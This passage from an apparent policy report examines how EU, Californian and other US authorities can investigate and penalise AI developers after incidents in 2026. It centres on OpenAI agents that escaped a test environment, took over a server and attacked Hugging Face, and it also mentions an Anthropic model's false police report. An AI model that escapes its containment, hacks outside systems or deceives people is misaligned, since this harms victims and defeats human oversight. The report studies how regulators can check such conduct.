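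The harm thresholds are a bigger problem, particularly in California. The state would want to know about an autonomous attack by hundreds of agents on another company, yet such an attack may fall outside three of the law's four categories. OpenAI's staff could have read the statute carefully and concluded in good faith that no report was due. SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter defines incidents slightly more broadly, because it also counts property damage after a theft of weights. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

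A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure would set lower thresholds but might not cover this case. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". An exception for contained tests is reasonable, since developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and officials do not need to hear about each instance, but there is no good reason to apply it once the agents have reached someone else's servers. SB 53's exception is better drafted because it depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit.

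The reporting rules mostly leave out near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. Signatories report data on near misses only as background to an incident that did occur, although a near miss can also oblige them to update a Model Report. SB 53 contains no duty to report them. The events of 26 May and 5 July show why this gap matters. Agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal server, which was strong evidence that the test environment did not contain them, but no outsider had yet been hurt. Officials might not have read a report in time or known what to do with it, but they could at least have asked why the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

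Eighty losses of control at one of the largest laboratories seems a manageable number, although the usual argument against reporting near misses is that agencies would receive too many to handle. The work would be especially manageable if each near miss took up a few lines in a quarterly log and only the worst required a full report. Companies might, however, record fewer near misses if each one could become evidence in a lawsuit. The Code tries to reduce that fear for serious incidents by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A near-miss scheme would probably need stronger protection.

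Finally, a report to one government does not routinely reach another. Cal OES may pass incident reports on but does not have to, and it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. The Code directs reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to align incident monitoring with a common reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. A shared format would make reports easier to compare, but would not by itself get them to other governments. None of these incident rules requires the developer to warn the victim, so Australia depended on OpenAI's decision to tell it.

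## How the EU can demand documents, test models and impose fines

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can look beyond what a provider states in a Model Report or an incident report. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand more documents, run its own tests on a model, require changes and fine the provider. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so providers do not face 27 national regulators on these duties.

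| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider can do | Maximum penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Whenever the AI Office chooses | Explain itself or offer commitments | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it | Ask for more time | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
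| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Object to the choice of experts | The same |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | When the measure is necessary and appropriate | Offer binding commitments instead | The same |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Read the file, reply in writing, go to court | Not applicable |

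The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe, but the Commission need not take them in that order. It can always skip the dialogue, and it can test a model for systemic risk without first requesting documents.

### Dialogue and requests for information

A structured dialogue is a set of talks that the AI Office may start with a provider before it requests information, access or changes. Before a request for access, the talks can cover the provider's internal tests and safeguards. A provider is not fined for declining to talk, but it can expect a formal request next. Until August 2026, the Office had almost no other tool. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler recalls the supervision of that period as very cooperative, though his firm represents providers and he saw it from their side.

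Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This could include the transcripts behind the few samples in a Code signatory's Model Report, or the first evaluation results the AI Office has ever had from a company that did not sign. National authorities can also have the AI Office request information for them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

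Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

The word "incomplete" matters most for risk evaluations. Suppose the Commission asked for all the records of a biology test, and the company sent every score but left out the transcripts in which the model had worked out the test's design. The company could be fined even though every score was correct.

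The Commission's requests must help it assess compliance with the Act, which makes it harder to request information about unreleased research models. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commission could ask OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that the model was on the EU market. It could probably also ask about the research prototype where the answers were relevant to GPT-5.6 Sol, since both ran in the same leaky test environment. OpenAI would have better grounds to resist broader questions about the prototype.

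### Alerts from the scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. *Article 90* of the EU AI Act allows the panel to send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and name a contact at the provider. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support the alert, which means at least 31 people if all seats are filled.

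An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use any of its powers to investigate, including evaluating the model. The panel can still put pressure on the Commission, because officials who ignored a reasoned warning from most of their own experts would have to explain why if the model later caused harm. But collecting 31 votes for an alert may take time when most members have full-time jobs elsewhere.

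### The Commission's own tests

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct an evaluation after consulting the Board. The Office may do so if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.

The Commission may request access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model directly) or by other technical means, including access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that officials can ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, which would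 let them test a version of the model without its safeguards.

Two further rules address ways a provider could spoil a test without refusing it. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Officials with a slow connection could not repeat a test as demanding as OpenAI's browser test of Astra. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the officials' activity, because the company could otherwise learn the test questions and train later models on them.

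The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call or public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the fastest route. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The rule is sensible, but it could still exclude many of the best candidates, because laboratories that specialise in testing frontier models often depend on income from the companies that make them.

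A provider can object that an expert lacks the required independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert falls short. This is a high standard for a company that may know little about the expert's other clients.

### Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal

Article 93 allows the European Commission to "request" three kinds of measure from a provider, which can be fined if it does not comply.

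- The provider must do what is needed to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative.
- The provider must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern".
- The provider must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks. If a provider had run no cyber tests, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55 but could not use the first item to make it run them. The Commission would have to test the model itself before it could require safeguards. The third measure is the harshest, but the Commission could use it without testing the model first, subject only to the general condition that it be necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably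 still expect strong evidence before letting the Commission take a model off the market.

A provider can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This appeals to both sides because it is quick and avoids a dispute over whether the provider broke the law, but the public might never get an official finding on what went wrong. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed.

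The European Commission's procedural regulation also allows interim measures in emergencies. The Commission can order them before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if an infringement appears likely at first sight. It can also stop a model from reaching the market. In theory, this makes up for a weakness in the Code, under which the Model Report may arrive on the day of release. But officials would then need to find an apparent breach within hours, or know about one beforehand.

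The power to impose interim measures may also be open to challenge, because Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention it. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation based on two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining procedures. A provider whose launch the Commission blocked could argue that stopping a launch is a new power, not a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that a power to withdraw models would achieve little if it could only use it too late.

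### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The two caps are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed cap applies, and the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15 per cent of its turnover.

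The same cap covers four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's rules for these models, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a requested measure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower cap of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not support it. Under a 1 per cent cap, the company with €40 billion in turnover would risk a fine of at most €400 million by withholding a damaging test result, and might prefer that to handing over proof of a breach that could bring a fine of up to €1.2 billion. Because the caps are equal, the company has less to gain by withholding the result.

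These are maximums. In setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under a code of practice, so signatories may receive a smaller fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually grow with each day of delay, but it sets no rate for them and does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them. A company that refused to hand over its records, even a very rich one, would therefore seem to face a single fine rather than one that increased over time.

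Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

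The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including an information request or an invitation to a dialogue, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The procedural rules set no deadline for finishing a case. Ten years is long enough in this industry that a fine could easily concern a model nobody uses any more.

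### The first letters, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), which reported on 26 August that the letters had gone out. The later date may reflect the publicity, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

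The letters covered safety and copyright. On safety, the AI Office asked providers how they protect their models, whether they use independent external evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market. On copyright, it asked companies how they comply with EU rules and told them to provide detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright letters went to companies that had neither published such summaries nor joined the Office's informal talks. If so, the Office was using its formal powers where cooperation had failed.

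More than 30 firms received letters, but the accounts disagree about which letters that number covers. Mondaq gives it for the copyright letters alone. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) connects it with replies about safety and security, and adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Boursorama quotes a Commission spokesman who gave the number for both subjects together. Mätzler describes a request to providers of general-purpose models, with additional Article 55 questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. On his account, only some of the firms had to answer in detail about severe risks, which seems plausible because far fewer providers owe the safety duties. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, and the number of firms that received the safety questions remains unclear.

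If the letters relied on Article 91, as Mondaq reports, the recipients had to answer them, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 has only one type of request for information about models, and the provider "shall supply" what is requested. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined if it chooses to answer and misleads the Commission. But that rule applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, such as certain products built on a provider's own model.

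### What has followed

The companies replied, and by early November the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved.

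Virkkunen told ECO and three other outlets that the companies had filed incident reports with the AI Office. Her statement is the best public evidence that OpenAI reported anything to the EU, but she did not say which incidents the reports covered or when they arrived. It therefore does not show whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on time. She also appeared to treat such escapes as reportable, though the Act's list of harms does not clearly support a reading that broad. Her remarks do not bind a court, but a cautious company would take note of them.

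She also admitted that the Commission had the reports but no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She put this down partly to the companies, which do not always know what their own agents are doing. That is a fair point, and it limits what any information request can achieve, because a company can only report the incidents it noticed.

As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have opened a formal proceeding, compelled a model evaluation, issued an order or imposed a fine under these powers. In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could open later. The Commission may have acted without announcing it, but a fine or the withdrawal of a model would be hard to keep secret.

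### Who would do the work

Current figures for the AI Office's staff and budget are hard to find, though they would be a better guide to its capacity than any description of its powers. A company's answer to an information request might contain thousands of transcripts, and the Office needs people with the time to read them and the expertise to notice that a test was too easy or that the testers gave up early.

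The scientific panel provides expertise but not full-time staff. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which includes specialists in testing models, cyberattacks and measuring training compute. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The Commission has not mentioned an alert from that meeting.

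The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as Verdict reported when enforcement began. He is also a member of the panel, which should help its concerns reach the officials who run evaluations. For technical help, the European Commission has put out a call for tenders on AI safety, one part of which covers evaluating agents. Contractors could fill gaps in the Office's staff, but the Office would still need people who can judge their work.

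In mid-September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it may not yet have had a suitable place to run the most sensitive tests. A regulator that asks for a frontier model's weights must be able to protect them at least as well as the developer does. Until the Commission can, testing the model on the provider's premises or through a remote connection may be safest, and the rules allow both.

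### Is the Commission too cautious?

Before August, critics had a strong case that the EU depended on AI companies to offer access to their models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the British AI Security Institute had already tested. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos only in June, after the EU had sought access for months.

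The Commission no longer needs an invitation to investigate, so criticism now has to be about how it uses its powers. It gained them on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, but did not send its specific questions about the incidents until 6 November, 96 days later. Its spokesman told reporters on 1 September that it was in close contact with both companies, and it may have asked many of the same questions informally. But if officials still did not know by November how many incidents had taken place in Europe, the informal contact had not worked very well.

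Virkkunen replies that the EU has the tools it needs. Arab48 reports her saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She added that the Commission draws on the panel's advice and guides companies on how to evaluate their models and how long that should take. She told ECO that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow. In September, a Commission spokesman said more bluntly that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

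The Commission also has decent legal reasons to be patient. The attack on Hugging Face took place before the Commission could fine anyone, and it is debatable how far the Act covered it. A fine over the attack could fail in court and weaken the Commission in later cases. It could also worsen trade tensions. The Next Web notes that President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs in July after it fined Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But the Google fine suggests that the Commission does not simply back away from American companies.

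These arguments justify caution about fines much better than they justify holding off on a compulsory test. Under Article 92, the Commission can start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk without proof that anyone broke the law and before the information requests are finished. Virkkunen herself sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. More letters to those companies will mostly produce more of their own accounts of their testing. If the Commission lacks the staff or secure facilities to check those accounts against a model, that would be a good reason for the delay, but it would also mean that the Commission cannot yet make much use of its most useful power.

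## How US authorities have investigated and sued developers

California has gone further than the European Commission by taking a developer to court. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit appears to rely on general business and nuisance law rather than SB 53. No US authority appears to have collected a penalty from a developer under any state frontier AI law.

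### Penalties under the state laws

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Nobody else can sue for it, including a company harmed by the violation.

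Because the cap is a fixed sum, it matters less to a company as its revenue grows.

| Annual revenue | Maximum for one violation | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| $40 billion | $1 million | 0.0025% |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. For that company, the EU's cap on fines of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times as much.

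California could narrow the gap by proving many violations, but SB 53 does not seem to specify how to count them. If a company ran a model for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework required, a court might find one violation or 60. The state would argue for 60, and the company would argue for one because it made a single decision and broke a single promise.

New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is 0.0075 per cent of $40 billion. The main duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect, so neither state has been able to penalise anyone for breaking them.

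### The first public allegation under SB 53

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level below "critical". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

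The safeguards in question are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, rather than to stop users from misusing it. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cyber risk, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. If it was right on both points, OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, the company stated that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

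The Midas Project's reading requires only the model's cyber rating as evidence, while OpenAI's also requires establishing whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nolan reports that OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

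The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken public action on the allegation since, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains unresolved.

OpenAI's position seems weakest on timing. The Midas Project argued persuasively that a company should clear up an unclear rule before it releases a model, since a promise does little good if the company can decide its meaning in the document announcing the release. However, SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks, so OpenAI could probably have added the autonomy condition openly, given a reason, and released the same model with the same safeguards. A win for the state might therefore establish only that OpenAI had lowered its own standard by the wrong procedure. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly called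 the law's floor low because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

A court could resolve the ambiguity either way. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear. If a court ruled for OpenAI on that ground, developers would have another reason to write vague frameworks. SB 53's good-faith defence does not seem to help OpenAI much, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

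To win such a case, the attorney general would need to know how OpenAI's staff understood the sentence before anyone outside the company complained. Emails, drafts of the framework or the Safety Advisory Group's records might contain that evidence, but SB 53 does not require a developer to file any of these.

Six months later, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen the law it had opposed, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

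### The investigation and the subpoena

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. He was one of the officials who had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, OpenAI signed a binding agreement at that time that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI can rewrite its framework on its own but presumably not this agreement, so the agreement may be easier to enforce.

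At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation. Bonta was also interested in at least one other developer. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him calling the matter a top priority for his office.

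A subpoena can obtain much more than SB 53's filings. Under California's general investigation law, the attorney general can demand existing records, written answers and sworn testimony. For the July attack, this could include:

- the transcripts and logs of the test, where a filing would contain at most a summary;
- incidents that injured nobody and so may not have been reportable;
- warnings from staff, and the reasons for resuming cyber evaluations on 7 July;
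- risk assessments that the company made but left out of its summaries.

A subpoena comes after someone suspects a problem, and it cannot make a company run new tests. The company can object that a demand is too broad or that a document is a confidential communication with its lawyers. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The filings SB 53 requires contain less than a subpoena can obtain, but officials receive them without having to know what to ask for.

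After the subpoena, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state's complaint says OpenAI provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Bonta's office added that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

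OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The two accounts are hard to judge without seeing the state's questions and the company's objections. Companies often answer broad demands in stages, and only about seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit. But if OpenAI mostly sent material it had already published, the state learned little from the subpoena, its strongest investigative tool.

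### What California alleges

The lawsuit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and of letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

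The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of interfering with Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. This claim may be harder to prove because the known damage from the July attack fell mainly on one company, so the state will probably have to rely on the other incidents and on the risk of greater harm.

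The complaint, as quoted by Smalley, objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with and training its models. But testers often need to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. The stronger objection is that OpenAI ran such tests in an environment it had reason to think was not secure. A court order banning the removal of safeguards would make risk evaluations worse, but an order to contain the tests properly would not.

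### Whether the lawsuit relies on SB 53

Press accounts of the complaint describe only the two claims, neither of which is under SB 53. The state also wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the Unfair Competition Law's penalty, and does not appear to be asking for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The state could argue, for example, that failing to report an incident under SB 53 was an unlawful business practice.

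| | A case under SB 53 | The lawsuit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, or a public nuisance |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Other money | None | Restoration of money or property, and surrender of profits |
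| Order to change how the company tests | Not provided | Requested |

The older laws have advantages. The Unfair Competition Law lacks the harm thresholds that make it hard to treat the attack as a reportable incident under SB 53. It also lets a judge order changes, and Reuters reports that Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely.

The penalty could turn out larger than it looks. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the maximum for each defendant would be

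80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

But in deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication, or each person misled, as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. Only 400 violations would be enough to reach $1 million. The claim about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI much more than the claim about break-ins, and possibly much more than a case under SB 53.

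OpenAI mainly argues that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also points out that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and written a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Reuters notes that the framework, published on 16 September, promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". These steps may persuade a judge to order less, but they do not address the allegation that earlier statements were misleading. No court has ruled on either claim.

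Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups filed a case under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. It describes incidents at more than one laboratory, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that the complaint's sources attribute to an Anthropic model. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, but private plaintiffs can seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law if they have themselves lost money or property. The groups may struggle to show this. If they succeed, private organisations could enforce safety promises in California without waiting for the attorney general.

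### What other states have demanded

On 3 August, 15 other attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI about the attack. In their letter, sent from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, they asked the company to preserve 11 classes of records. These included any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves, all materials on evaluations of advanced hacking, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards. They also told OpenAI to stop the hacking evaluations until it had shown that it could run them in a controlled way.

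The letter's main legal effect was on OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence. A company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the letter made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect one. The letter also warned that failing to preserve records could lead to court sanctions. It could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything or to stop testing.

Alabama, one of the 15, also served OpenAI with a subpoena in August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any incident that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a device, network, account or database. This definition is far broader than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident because it applies regardless of how much harm followed. The subpoena also shows that a state without a frontier AI law can demand detailed records about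 a risk evaluation.

Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to users.

Much of the other state activity has little to do with risk evaluations. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, describes a subpoena that 42 states sent jointly in June. It covers advertising, the handling of health data, the treatment of children and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users). A joint subpoena would also be an efficient way for states to request test results. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused users.

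### What the FTC and the Senate can compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is conducting an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. It has two main ways to obtain information. A civil investigative demand works much like California's subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony about a suspected violation. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports on their practices without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. This second power suits risk evaluations well because the FTC could ask every large developer the same questions and compare the answers. The FTC may need a court to enforce either type of demand.

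The FTC can act against deceptive claims about safety, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks that order. It also has no general authority to decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Its probe may therefore be more useful for the evidence it collects than for any penalties. The FTC must keep much of that evidence confidential, although it can share some with state law enforcement.

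Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A single senator's letter has no legal force, so OpenAI can decline to answer it, but if it answers with a deliberate lie, it may commit a crime. A Senate committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena under its rules, and the Senate can go to court to enforce it. The Senate can publish what it receives, which Cal OES cannot do with a confidential summary, and can use the evidence to write a law. It cannot fine a developer for unsafe testing or order the developer to change its methods.

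### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The California Department of Justice counts three attempts and says Bonta opposed all of them. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

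In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force must persuade a judge that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 is most vulnerable to the argument that it compels speech.

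As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override state AI rules, and no court appears to have blocked SB 53. New York and Illinois can still go ahead with their own rules in January. This could change quickly if Congress passed one of the AI bills now under discussion, because a law creating national duties could also displace the states' versions. Many state officials want federal rules. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. They would presumably accept federal rules more readily if states could still set stricter ones.

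A federal ban on state AI laws would probably harm SB 53 more than California's lawsuit. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every business, and the ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 exempted such laws. OpenAI could still argue that a court order about how it tests its models amounts to AI regulation. Without SB 53, California would lose the scheduled filings and would have to learn of the next dangerous test from a victim, a journalist or the company itself before it could send a subpoena.

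## Audits and evaluations by outside parties

A regulator that lacks the staff to check a developer's claims can rely on outsiders to audit the developer or evaluate its model. An audit determines whether the developer did what it promised or what the law required, while an independent evaluation determines what the model can do and how it behaves.

A company might commit in its safety framework to testing whether each model can carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. An auditor would check whether the company kept that commitment by looking for the test plan, the results and the record of the release decision. An evaluator would test the model directly by having it attack a target. The company could pass the audit even if its test was so easy that it revealed nothing, and a test run a week late could cause it to fail even if the model was harmless.

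| What the outsider needs | For an audit | For an independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Framework, test records, approvals, incident logs | Earlier results and enough about the model to design good tests |
| Staff | The people who ran the tests and approved the release | Engineers who can explain the model and solve technical problems |
| Model | Often no access at all | The most capable version, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's written reasoning |
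| Time | Enough to sample a year of decisions | Usually several weeks, because a rushed test can miss abilities |

An auditor who must judge whether a test was good enough, not just whether it took place, also needs most of an evaluator's access and skills.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

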